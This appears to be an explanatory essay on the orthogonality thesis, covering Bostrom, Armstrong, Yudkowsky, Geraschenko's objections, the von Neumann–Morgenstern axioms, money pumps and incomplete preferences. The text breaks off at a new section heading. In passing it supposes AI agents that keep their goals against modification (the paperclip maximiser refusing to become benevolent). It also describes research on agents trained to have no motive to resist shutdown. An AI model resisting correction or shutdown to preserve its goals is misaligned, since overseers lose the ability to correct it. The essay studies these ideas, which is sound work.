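# Which final goals can a powerful agent have? Coherence, symmetry and the limits of the orthogonality thesis

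## What does the orthogonality thesis say, and which goals does it cover?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning the thing it ultimately wants. The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence and final goals on perpendicular, or "orthogonal", axes, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. The thesis comes up mainly in debates about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because many people expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out which goals are worth having. If Bostrom is right, intelligence alone is no reason to expect this.

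All defenders of the orthogonality thesis exclude some goals from it, but they do not all exclude the same ones. Critics have disputed which goals it covers since the year it appeared.

### Agents, goals and utility

An agent is anything that chooses its actions based on what it expects them to cause. People are agents, and companies and chess programs also count if we read the definition generously. There is no agreed test for whether a system has a goal. Stuart Armstrong uses an informal one in *General Purpose Intelligence*, a paper defending the thesis. By his test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals.

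Bostrom uses "intelligence", or capability, narrowly to refer to skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, whether or not those ends are sensible.

The orthogonality thesis concerns only final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and not instrumental goals, which it wants as a means to something else. The page *Orthogonality* in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of one person who learns carpentry to build a table and a neighbour who learns it for the pleasure of the work. Carpentry is an instrumental goal for the first person and a final goal for the neighbour.

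To reason precisely about goals, theorists replace them with preferences. A preference ordering ranks outcomes from best to worst. A utility function also gives each outcome a number, so that an agent facing uncertainty can multiply each number by the probability of its outcome, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total, its expected utility. Suppose an agent wants paperclips and must choose between two machines. One makes 4 paperclips for certain, while the other makes 10 with probability one half and otherwise none. If the agent's utility is the number of paperclips, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, against 4 for the certain machine, so the agent gambles. If its utility is the square root of that number, the certain machine has a utility of 2 and the gamble only about 1.58, so it chooses the certain machine. Both versions of the agent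 want paperclips, and both prefer more to fewer when the outcomes are certain. The phrase "wants paperclips" therefore fits many utility functions, and a rule that excludes some of them need not exclude the goal.

Some preferences, such as circular ones, fit no utility function. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then A's utility would have to be greater than itself.

### Bostrom's thesis and Armstrong's narrower one

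Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that nearly every level of intelligence "could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal". His deliberately odd examples are machines that care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, computing the digits of pi for ever, or maximising the number of paperclips. The paperclip maximiser, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces to a paper Bostrom published in 2003, has become the standard example. Bostrom claims only that most such combinations are logically possible, and he adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might still be hard in practice.

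Bostrom connects the thesis with David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an agent could learn every fact without acquiring a new motive. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume's view, because even if certain beliefs motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire could override them, or a highly intelligent agent might never come to hold them.

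Because Bostrom uses "intelligence" in a narrow sense, he can also allow that an intelligent agent might have goals many philosophers would call irrational. His example is Derek Parfit's hedonist, who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way unless they fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no stand, because such a man could still be a faultless planner. The hedonist treats Tuesdays differently from other days for no further reason, so Bostrom's answer already commits him to the view that this kind of asymmetry need not make an agent less capable.

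Bostrom attaches three caveats to the thesis. A very unintelligent system might be unable to hold very complex motivations, because they would overload its memory. Motivations may also have to play a working part in an agent's decisions to count as the agent's own, and that takes processing power. Finally, a mind that can modify itself may not keep its initial combination of intelligence and goals. For example, an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might soon stop being intelligent.

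In 2012 Bostrom called these constraints weak. Lincoln Cannon objected in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?* (2012) that they look strong, because for any given agent, innumerable purposes are too complex and innumerable others undermine themselves once the agent acts on them. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* restated the caveats without the word "weak". Cannon noticed the change and argued in *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) that the caveats, strictly read, defeat the thesis. But the number of excluded goals doesn't show how strong the constraints are, since innumerable goals can remain after innumerable others are excluded, just as infinitely many odd numbers remain after the even ones are removed. And the caveat about memory concerns unintelligent agents with complex goals, whereas the dispute is about very intelligent agents with goals as simple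 as making paperclips.

Armstrong concedes more than Bostrom does. "The Orthogonality thesis, taken literally, is false," he writes, giving the counterexample of an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it could become. (A Gödel statement for a system of reasoning is a true sentence that the system cannot prove, so becoming more intelligent only gives the agent a different statement to prove.) He therefore excludes all goals that refer intrinsically to the agent's own intelligence, whether directly, as in a wish to be much less efficient, or indirectly, as in a wish to impress people who would like the agent to be less efficient. He also excludes goals too complex to use, because an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or twenty years to consult, will not function as an intelligent being. *agi ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence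 Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, includes a similar limit in the thesis itself, claiming only that intelligence can serve "any compact goal".

Armstrong's narrowed thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's intelligence. He drops the idea that intelligence and goals "freely vary", which suggests change, and claims only that such combinations are possible. For agents that people could actually build, he makes the even weaker claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals.

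Armstrong argues mainly by drawing out what someone who denies the thesis must believe. They must believe that there is some goal G that no efficient algorithm in the real world could have. A designer with unlimited time and intelligence, who also had goal G, would then fail to build such an algorithm. So would a human society with a million years and every incentive, and no training or evolution would ever produce one. A well-resourced society that badly wanted to achieve G by its own efforts would also fail, which Armstrong thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature. The argument is strong when G is a state of the world that people could bring about if paid to. It is much weaker for circular preferences, because no state of affairs would count as success.

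Armstrong avoids that problem partly through his starting assumptions. He observes that the thesis is trivially true for a machine that runs on an explicit utility function, since its builders could swap in another function. He concedes that neural networks and human beings do not work like that, and argues their case separately. But an earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*, treats any goal, at the most abstract level, as equivalent to maximising a utility function. That definition excludes circular preferences before the argument begins.

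### The weak and strong forms

Yudkowsky split the thesis in two in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI. He begins by supposing that aliens credibly offered humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. We would have no special intellectual difficulty in working out how to make a great many. We could estimate how many paperclips a given policy would yield and look for policies with high yields.

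The weak form follows from this, since if the search for paperclip-rich policies is tractable, meaning that it doesn't take an impossible amount of computation, some possible agent makes paperclips because it wants them. According to the strong form, such an agent involves no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve the goal. It need not be twisted or inefficient, or hide anything from itself. Yudkowsky writes that the strong form would be refuted if an agent could keep loving paperclips only by never noticing how pointless they are, and a hired superintelligence without this blind spot could therefore outthink it. The supplement to the 2025 book has a softer version, in which it is "almost never that much harder" to pursue a goal for its own sake than for instrumental reasons.

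Both forms of the thesis require the goal to be tractable, so neither implies that a competent agent could exist for the following two goals. The first is to make the SHA512 hash of the quantum state of the universe equal to zero as often as possible. SHA512 is a function that scrambles any piece of data into a string of 512 bits, and nobody knows how to control the result. The aliens could offer any sum and we would still have no idea where to start. The second is to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd at once, which is a contradiction.

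Armstrong treats contradictory goals differently. He calls disproving *modus ponens* (the rule that "if P then Q" together with P yields Q) a perfectly fine goal for an intelligence. He reasons that the agent will soon see that its task amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted. His position is compatible with Yudkowsky's, because Armstrong is talking about trying and Yudkowsky about succeeding, but they differ on what counts as a goal. The apple example counts if a goal is whatever an agent can strive for, but not if it has to be something an agent can be good at bringing about.

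Yudkowsky also counts only one kind of difficulty as belonging to the goal, the difficulty of finding actions that lead to paperclips. If an agent could easily go on caring about all sapient life, or build successors that do, but could not manage the same for paperclips, he would take that as evidence against the thesis, because he wants it to be "empirically-true-in-practice" and not true by definition. He also excludes goals that prescribe a way of thinking instead of a result, such as making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips.

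The claim requires only that at least one suitable design exists, so it can be true even if some architectures can hold only certain goals. AIXI-tl, a theoretical reward-maximising agent, can have only goals that are functions of its own sensory data. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because evolution shaped perception, learning and reasoning to serve survival, which makes evolved intelligence value-laden from the start. That may well be true of organisms, but it would count against the existence claim only if intelligence could not arise in any other way.

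### Geraschenko's challenge

Anton Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a comment he posted to Arbital on 15 January of that year, accused defenders of a switch that they might not notice themselves making. Under attack they retreat to a reading of the thesis that is true but useless, and when they want the thesis to do some work they rely on one that is useful but implausible. To bring this out he asked about five kinds of agent. Are there arbitrarily powerful ones

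1. that have circular preferences,
2. that aim to maximise paperclips,
3. that aim to maximise phlogiston, a substance early chemists wrongly thought burning things gave off,
4. that do not reflect on themselves,
5. whose values align with humanity's?

The defenders he had talked to denied the first because they took "goal space" to exclude circular preferences. Geraschenko wanted to know what else it excludes. He thought other restrictions were very likely once an agent "groks things like symmetry", meaning it thoroughly understands that some apparent differences between outcomes aren't real.

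From this he built a dilemma about the meaning of "goal space". If it means the goals that our current understanding of intelligence does not exclude, the thesis is probably false, because that understanding is poor and will presumably come to exclude more. If it means the goals that powerful agents can have, the thesis is the tautology that powerful agents can have the goals they can have. He thought this tautology was harmful because it draws attention away from the interesting question of what those goals are, and he urged readers to "narrow down goal space".

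Geraschenko mainly objected to an argument based on the number of possible minds. The Arbital article considers minds that take a million bits to specify. There are 2^1,000,000 of them, so a statement of the form "some mind has property P" has that many chances to be true. Geraschenko compared this to arguing that some integer must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many integers. Every integer above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation (60 is 2 × 2 × 3 × 5), and a theorem rules out exceptions however many integers there are. He said the space of minds is likewise "vast, but not arbitrary", and he saw no reason to rule out theorems showing that great cognitive power restricts goals.

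Yudkowsky conceded part of this. He agreed that the argument from numbers proves too much, because it would support circular preferences just as well as a preference for paperclips. He kept it only because it weakens the assumption that every AI must want some particular thing. He based his case on later arguments, beginning with reflective stability. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he can foresee the murders and does not want them. A paperclip maximiser would refuse to become benevolent for the same sort of reason. Yudkowsky's point was that this argument, unlike the one from numbers, does not support circular preferences equally well.

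He thought paperclips and phlogiston get the same answer. He accepted that arbitrarily powerful agents that do not reflect may exist as mathematical objects, but doubted that we can learn much from them about AIs in the long run.

His most important reply was that every argument he knew of that depends on orthogonality still holds if we consider only agents without circular preferences: "A friendly one should still exist, a paperclip maximizer should still exist."

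Geraschenko was not satisfied. He had never claimed that all powerful agents end up with the same values, and he pointed out that orthogonality could be false even if they don't. (Armstrong's draft makes the same distinction between "convergence", on which all superintelligences that humans design share a small set of goals, and "incompleteness", on which some goals are out of reach for all of them. Incompleteness is enough to contradict the thesis.) In further comments below the Arbital article, Geraschenko criticized the stability argument. He argued that Gandhi's refusal shows that an agent will try to keep its preferences, but not that it can become arbitrarily powerful while keeping them. An agent that clung to circular preferences might stay weak for that reason. He made a similar complaint about tractability, which seemed to him to measure how hard a goal is to accomplish, not how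 hard it is to hold. This second complaint applies only to the weak form of the thesis. The strong form already asserts that holding the goal adds no difficulty, so there Geraschenko was asking for a proof of something Yudkowsky had openly claimed.

Yudkowsky repeatedly revised the article they were arguing over in 2017 and 2018, after their exchange, according to the history at Alignment Forum's *Orthogonality Thesis*. In an earlier version, the thesis was expected to hold for goals that do not refer to themselves or to decision algorithms. In the later version, the goals only have to avoid singling out particular methods of optimisation. The goal space therefore changed between versions, which gives some support to Geraschenko's complaint that the term is vague.

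Geraschenko worried about the step from goals we can describe to goals a powerful agent can have. A later essay, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, questions the step from what such agents could want to what they probably will want. It argues that Bostrom's and Armstrong's papers are about which goals are possible and tell us almost nothing about which are probable. In one version of an accompanying poll on what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 readers chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a differently worded version, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are small and the results are sensitive to phrasing, so they show little except that the thesis's name confuses people.

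We can avoid Geraschenko's dilemma in roughly the way he recommended, by first defining goal space as all the goals, or all the patterns of preference, that anyone can describe, and then finding out which of them a powerful agent cannot have. The thesis is then not a tautology, and we can check its claim that such an agent can have "almost any" goal against what we find.

A ban on circular preferences can rule out almost every pattern of preference and still allow any outcome to be an agent's favourite. Take three outcomes and suppose that an agent prefers one member of every pair. There are three pairs and so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns of preference, of which 2 are circular and 6 are rankings. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion patterns, but only 3,628,800 rankings, so the ban leaves roughly one pattern in ten million. Each of the ten outcomes still comes first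 in a tenth of those rankings. If one outcome is a universe full of paperclips and another is a flourishing humanity, an agent can still want either above everything else.

So Yudkowsky's reply succeeds for circular preferences. He uses the thesis to argue that people could build a benevolent AI, and that if they tried and failed, the AI would not become benevolent on its own. Even a very small goal space would support both claims if it contained a benevolent goal and a harmful one, but it might not contain both. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubted in the same comments that all goals allow equal efficiency, and he thought human values were more likely to be excluded than paperclip maximizing.

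The reply also doesn't automatically apply to symmetry requirements. A ban on cycles restricts only how preferences relate to each other, while a symmetry requirement also restricts what they can be about. An agent that must treat two people as interchangeable cannot have the welfare of just one of them as its final goal, even if its preferences contain no cycles.

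## Which preferences do the axioms of rational choice exclude?

The ban on circular preferences is part of a set of conditions, or axioms, that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern stated in the 1940s. Preferences that satisfy all the axioms are called coherent, and they fit a utility function. If every powerful agent must be coherent, powerful agents can have only the goals that the axioms allow. The full set of axioms, like the ban on cycles alone, still allows any outcome to be an agent's favourite.

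### The four axioms and the theorem

The axioms concern lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, and a certain outcome is simply a lottery with one outcome at probability 1. X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. If X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, the agent strictly prefers X, or X ≻ Y for short. If both hold, it is indifferent. The expression pX + (1 − p)Z stands for a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. The philosopher Elliott Thornley lists the axioms in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), in roughly this form:

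1. Completeness: for all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
2. Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
3. Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every Z and every p between 0 and 1. An agent that prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water.
4. Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. A small enough risk of Z is worth taking for the sake of X, and a large enough one is not.

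According to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

When there is a best outcome and a worst one, we can assign them utilities of 1 and 0. The utility of any outcome Y in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting Y for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The axioms guarantee that there is exactly one such p. If the best outcome for the two paperclip-loving agents from the last section is 10 paperclips and the worst is none, the agent whose utility is the number of paperclips will give up 4 certain paperclips for any chance of 10 above 40%. The agent whose utility is the square root of that number will do so only if the chance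 is above about 63%.

The theorem doesn't imply anything about what happens to an agent that violates the axioms. Thornley stresses this because writers on AI often cite the theorem as proof that incoherent agents lose things they value. That conclusion requires a separate argument.

### Money pumps

The usual argument is the money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay a cent for the swap. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A and one cent, then B for C and one cent, then A for B and one cent. The agent accepts all three offers. It now has A again and is three cents poorer, and nothing stops it from repeating the same trades.

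An agent that knows about all three offers in advance can avoid the loss. It knows it would accept the third, so at the second offer it is choosing between keeping C and ending up with A, three cents poorer. It prefers C, so it refuses the second offer. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives a version that works on agents with foresight. The trader first asks for one cent to go away and leave the agent with A. If the agent refuses, the trader offers to swap A for B. If it refuses that too, the trader offers to swap A for C. Accepting any offer ends the sequence.

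The agent reasons backwards. At the last offer it would take C, which it prefers to A. So at the second offer it is choosing between B and C, and it would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between B and A minus one cent. It prefers A minus one cent and pays, although it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson shows that a longer sequence of the same kind can make such an agent pay over a million dollars, provided that small changes in its wealth leave its preferences cyclic.

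This pump works on strict cycles of any length, but transitivity can fail without a strict cycle. Suppose someone is indifferent between one and two lumps of sugar in coffee, and between two and three, because they cannot taste the difference, but prefers three lumps to one. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic pump does not cover cases like this. Gustafsson covers them with other pumps and also offers pumps for completeness and independence.

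He finds only something close to a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might refuse any gamble that could lead to C, however small the risk. It will then pay the same cent to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of C as to remove a 10% chance. This looks odd, but it isn't a certain loss, because the cent buys a lower risk of C.

### Does a capable agent have to avoid them?

Gustafsson concludes that certain preferences are irrational, but he says he is not trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. On his view, a set of preferences is irrational if it would lead to a foreseeable loss in some possible situation, even one that never arises. A loss that never occurs does not make an agent less intelligent in Bostrom's sense, so we need a further premise to conclude that an agent with irrational preferences is not capable.

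That premise holds for only some cycles. To profit from a cycle, someone has to know about it, want to exploit it, and control the things the agent would trade. Coherence also gives little protection against cheats, who usually rely on lies, threats or better information. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists what must be true before the danger of such losses changes an agent. The agent must be able to detect the incoherence and alter its own preferences, and the realistic losses must be large enough to matter. The agent must also treat the losses as a reason to change, though it could instead conclude that losing the money was fine because every trade was an improvement.

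Companies in very competitive markets still use majority votes, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y from best to worst, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, then their board, voting by majority, prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

Removing incoherence also has drawbacks. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that fully coherent expected utility maximisation is computationally intractable, and that an agent with limited computing power often has better uses for it. An agent with cyclic preferences may also have a reason to keep the cycle. Suppose it prefers C to A, but redesigns itself, or builds a successor, to prefer A to C. The new agent will pay to swap C for A, even though the old agent prefers C.

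The answer to Geraschenko's first question, whether arbitrarily powerful agents with circular preferences exist, therefore depends on how often the agent has to choose between the outcomes in the cycle. An agent that faces those choices every day would waste much of its effort, moving the world towards A on Monday and away from A on Tuesday. But an agent that wants paperclips above all else could be as capable as any other if its only cycle is among three mediocre outcomes it will never have to choose between. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can reasonably exclude the first kind of cycle and allow the second without weakening the thesis.

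### How much the axioms exclude

Suppose, though, that a powerful agent must have no cycles at all. The last section's counts for three and ten outcomes follow a general formula. With n options there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) patterns of strict preference, of which only n! (that is, n × (n − 1) × ... × 1) are rankings, and the share of rankings shrinks very quickly as n grows:

| Options | Patterns of preference | Rankings | Share that are rankings | Rankings with a given option first |
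|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 3 in 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 120 | 1 in 8.5 | 24 |
| 10 | 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | 1 in 9.7 million | 362,880 |
| 20 | 1.6 × 10^57 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 1 in 6.5 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^17 |

If we put one option first, we can arrange the others in (n − 1)! ways, so each option comes first in exactly 1/n of the rankings.

Most of the patterns that transitivity excludes have no favourite. With ten options, a given option beats the other nine in 1 of every 2^9 = 512 patterns. Two options cannot both beat all the others, so 10 in every 512 patterns, or about 2%, have a favourite. In the other 98%, whichever option the agent has, it would prefer another. If a pattern has a favourite but contains a cycle among the other options, we can remove the cycle by changing the preferences among those options, and the favourite stays the same. Any option can therefore still be the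 favourite under transitivity.

These figures only count patterns. They don't measure how likely a real agent is to have any of them, because that depends on how the agent came about.

### Why coherence cannot exclude a goal by its content

The same holds for all four axioms together, and for lotteries as well as guaranteed outcomes, because no particular outcome appears in any of the axioms. We can prove this by relabelling the outcomes.

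Let ≽ be any coherent preference relation, with utility function u. Let π be a relabelling of the outcomes, a rule that sends each outcome o to an outcome π(o) so that exactly one outcome is sent to each outcome. The simplest case swaps two outcomes and leaves the rest unchanged. For a lottery X, let πX be the lottery that gives each π(o) the probability that X gives o. Let ≽′ be the preference relation for which πX ≽′ πY exactly when X ≽ Y.

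The new relation is complete and transitive, because each of its comparisons copies one of the old ones. Independence and continuity also involve mixtures, but relabelling a mixture has the same result as mixing the relabelled lotteries:

π(pX + (1 − p)Z) = pπX + (1 − p)πZ.

So the new relation copies the old one here too, and it satisfies all four axioms. Its utility function is u′, where u′(π(o)) = u(o).

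Suppose, for example, that a coherent agent ranks a flourishing humanity first and a universe full of paperclips last. Swap the two. The result is an agent that ranks paperclips first and a flourishing humanity last, takes exactly the same attitude to risk, and is exactly as coherent. In general, if some coherent agent has a as its favourite outcome, then for any other outcome b we can swap a and b and get a coherent agent whose favourite is b. Coherence alone therefore cannot exclude a final goal because of what the goal is about. Gustafsson calls expected utility theory a "structural requirement", and the proof shows how literally we can take that. (Some critics go further and argue that coherence excludes no behaviour either, if we describe outcomes finely enough.)

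The proof works for any set of axioms that doesn't single out particular outcomes, not just these four. It fails for a rule such as "an outcome in which Ann gets the money must rank equally with one in which Bob does", because relabelling the outcomes can break that tie. It also doesn't show whether an agent can get what it wants, since an agent can be perfectly coherent even if its goal is intractable, like Yudkowsky's hash goal. So the proof answers one possible objection to the orthogonality thesis but doesn't show that the thesis is true.

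### Agents that cannot compare everything

Completeness is the most disputed axiom. The mathematician Robert Aumann, who gave the first systematic account of expected utility without it in 1962, found it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", according to *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021). He meant that it is doubtful even as an ideal, whether or not people live up to it.

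Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg (A) and a long-lost wedding album (B). An agent may have no preference between them, and adding a dollar to the egg (A+) may well not create one. Such an agent is not indifferent between A and B. If it were, then because it prefers A+ to A, it would by transitivity also prefer A+ to B, just as an extra dollar would decide a choice between two pots of ten dollars each. Thornley and Gustafsson call this lack of preference without indifference a preferential gap.

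An agent with a gap in its preferences can choose arbitrarily when it has to choose, so we can't infer a preference from a single choice. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises a similar problem with the data developers use to fit AI systems to human values. Developers generally ask people to pick one of two answers and don't let them reply that the two are incomparable, so the data look complete whether or not the people's preferences are.

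Such gaps need not be a defect. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact conditions under which examples like the egg and the album reveal incompleteness. They conclude that the examples need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and arguably reveal one only if the underlying preferences are complete. An agent with complete preferences that had no strict preference between B and A, or between B and A+, would have to be indifferent in both cases, which violates transitivity.

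### Gustafsson's pump for completeness

The simplest money pump against gaps comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. The agent holds the egg. It can swap the egg for the album, then give up the album and a dollar to get the egg back. It has no preference against either swap, so it may make both and end up with the egg it started with and a dollar less. But its preferences also allow it to stop after the first swap and keep the album, in which case the trader has only exchanged an album for an egg.

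Gustafsson builds a pump that does force the loss. He first argues for a rule of precaution, under which an agent should not enter a choice that might leave it with a worse version of what it can have now, unless it also has some prospect of getting something it prefers. If the agent made both swaps, he says, it should regret the first, because that was when it gave up something better than what it ended up with. At the second swap, the egg on its original terms is already gone, and the agent only passes up an album that it doesn't prefer to what it gets. Whether the first swap was rational cannot depend on what the agent does later, so the first swap is irrational even if the agent never makes the second.

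Now suppose a difference of two dollars would not make the agent prefer the egg to the album, or the album to the egg. The agent holds the egg, and a trader makes it four offers in turn. Accepting any of them ends the sequence.

1. Pay one dollar and keep the egg.
2. Pay two dollars and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay one dollar.

At the fourth offer the agent has no preference, so it might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer therefore risks getting the album minus a dollar, and the only other possible outcome is the egg, which the agent doesn't prefer to the album. By the rule of precaution, it takes the album at the third offer. At the second offer it therefore chooses between the egg minus two dollars and the album, and it might choose either. Refusing the first offer thus risks getting the egg minus two dollars and can't lead to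 anything the agent prefers to the egg minus one dollar, so the rule tells it to accept. It pays a dollar for an egg it could have kept for free by refusing all four offers.

### Thornley's way out

Thornley replies that the agent can follow a simple policy of never choosing anything it likes strictly less than an option it has already turned down. In Chang's pump, an agent that has traded the egg for the album will then keep the album rather than accept the egg minus a dollar.

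The policy also protects the agent from Gustafsson's four offers. An agent that reaches the fourth offer has turned down the album at the third, so it will not accept the album minus a dollar, and it keeps the egg. Refusing the third offer is therefore safe. The agent rejects the second offer because it is worse than the egg minus a dollar, which the agent has already turned down. So at the first offer, the agent can foresee that refusing will get it either the egg or the album at full value. It refuses because the egg is better than the egg minus a dollar and the album is not worse.

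Thornley also argues that the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences. Suppose the agent can take A now or move on to a choice between B and C. It moves on, and the policy forbids B because B is worse than A. The policy would force the agent to act against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then B and C would both be worse than A, since strict preference is transitive, and an agent with foresight would have taken A. The argument assumes that the agent knows in advance which offers are coming, but a money pump argument has to assume this too, since otherwise we could blame the loss on ignorance.

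Gustafsson's money pump relies on the principle that only the options still available should matter to a choice. By this principle, the egg the agent gave up is a sunk cost and should not influence its next choice. This is a serious argument about what ideal rationality requires, but Thornley has the better case about what a capable agent will do, because remembering what it turned down saves the agent money without sacrificing anything it cares about.

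Memory doesn't help an agent with circular preferences in the same way. To escape the money pump for cycles, that agent would have to turn down the last offer and keep A, even though it strictly prefers C. An agent with incomplete preferences only has to choose where it has no preference. This is why excluding circular preferences is much easier to defend than excluding incomplete ones.

The dispute also affects the other axioms because, as Thornley points out, Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness and don't work without it. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C, which violates transitivity. Someone could try to pump it by offering it A or C, waiting for it to pick C, and then charging it one cent to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. But if the agent knows these swaps are coming,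 it can see that picking C will leave it with A minus two cents, so it takes A at the start.

### Do the gaps last?

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued the opposite in *Why Not Subagents?*, claiming that incomplete preferences do lead an agent to choose a worse strategy when a better one is available. Wentworth had earlier defended an agent that won't trade anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy. An agent that trades only for things it strictly prefers is safe from Chang's pump. But suppose it holds the egg and can swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. It refuses the first trade because it doesn't strictly prefer the album, and so misses the dollar.

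Sami Petersen proved in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) that an agent using a different rule is never forced into a certain loss and never drifts into one, even when chance events affect which offers it gets. The agent compares whole plans. It drops any plan that is worse than another available plan and picks freely among the rest. At later stages, it never switches to a plan that it could earlier have improved on. In the pizza-style case, it drops "keep the egg" at the start because another plan ends with the egg plus a dollar.

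He doesn't need full transitivity for this. It is enough that no chain of preferences with at least one strict link leads from an option back to itself. This weaker condition still excludes circular preferences.

Chance events do create a difficulty. Suppose an agent values forests and libraries but has no rate of exchange between them, and a fair coin will decide its options. On heads it can have 1 forest or 3 libraries, and on tails 3 forests or 1 library. If it treats the two cases separately, it might choose the forest on heads and the library on tails, for an average of half a forest and half a library. The reverse plan gives it an average of 1.5 of each. To avoid the worse plan, it has to make both choices together, before the coin lands. Three plans then remain, with average yields of 2 forests, 2 libraries, or 1.5 of each, and the agent still has no preference among them.

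But once it has settled on one of the three, it acts just as an agent with some fixed rate of exchange would. Wentworth made this point in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, saying that, as he understood the rule, the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answered with an agent that chooses from A, A+ and B, and has a gap between B and each of the other two. If it takes B, that doesn't show that it prefers B to A+, because it might take A+ if it faced the same choice again. Nor can we treat it as indifferent between B and A+, because it would then have to prefer B to A, and it doesn't.

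Petersen also considers agents that come across options they had never thought of. Here the rule can make an agent's choices look more complete over time, because options it turned down earlier rule out some later ones. He proves that this happens only if new options appear, and that the number of mutually incomparable options limits the effect, which always leaves some gaps.

Wentworth and Petersen are to some extent answering different questions. Wentworth is right that once an agent has started on a plan, a complete preference will often predict its behavior as well as an incomplete one. But Petersen's results are the relevant ones for determining which preferences a capable agent can have, and they show that an agent doesn't need complete preferences to avoid foreseeable losses.

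### What incomplete preferences add to goal space

If capable agents can have gaps in their preferences, goal space is much larger than the set of utility functions. With three options and no ties, there are 6 complete rankings. If we allow gaps and keep strict preference transitive, there are 19 patterns. With ten options, there are about 3.6 million complete rankings and about 6.6 trillion patterns when gaps are allowed.

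Mathematicians describe such preferences with a set of utility functions instead of just one. The agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as high an expected utility. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets this as unanimity among a family of complete preferences. For the egg and the album, two functions are enough. One gives the egg 100 points and the album 50, the other reverses these scores, and both add a point for each dollar. Both score the egg plus a dollar above the egg alone, but they rank the egg and the album in opposite orders. A set with one function represents an ordinary complete preference, so allowing gaps removes no goals from goal space.

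Some of the additions are goals that people have reason to want in an agent. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in simple grid worlds where pressing a button delays shutdown. The agents are meant to have preferences only between histories of the same length. They should collect as many coins as they can in any given running time, but they should have no preference about how long they run, and so no motive to resist shutdown. The reward encourages them to choose at random among the available lengths.

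No single utility function fits this goal. If the agent were indifferent between a short run with 1 coin and a long run with 5, and also between a short run with 2 coins and that same long run, it would have to be indifferent between 1 coin and 2 coins in a short run. But it prefers 2. Its lack of preference about running time must therefore be a gap in its preferences rather than indifference. If capable agents had to have complete preferences, they could still want coins, but not without also having preferences about running time.

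## Can any behaviour be made coherent by describing outcomes more finely?

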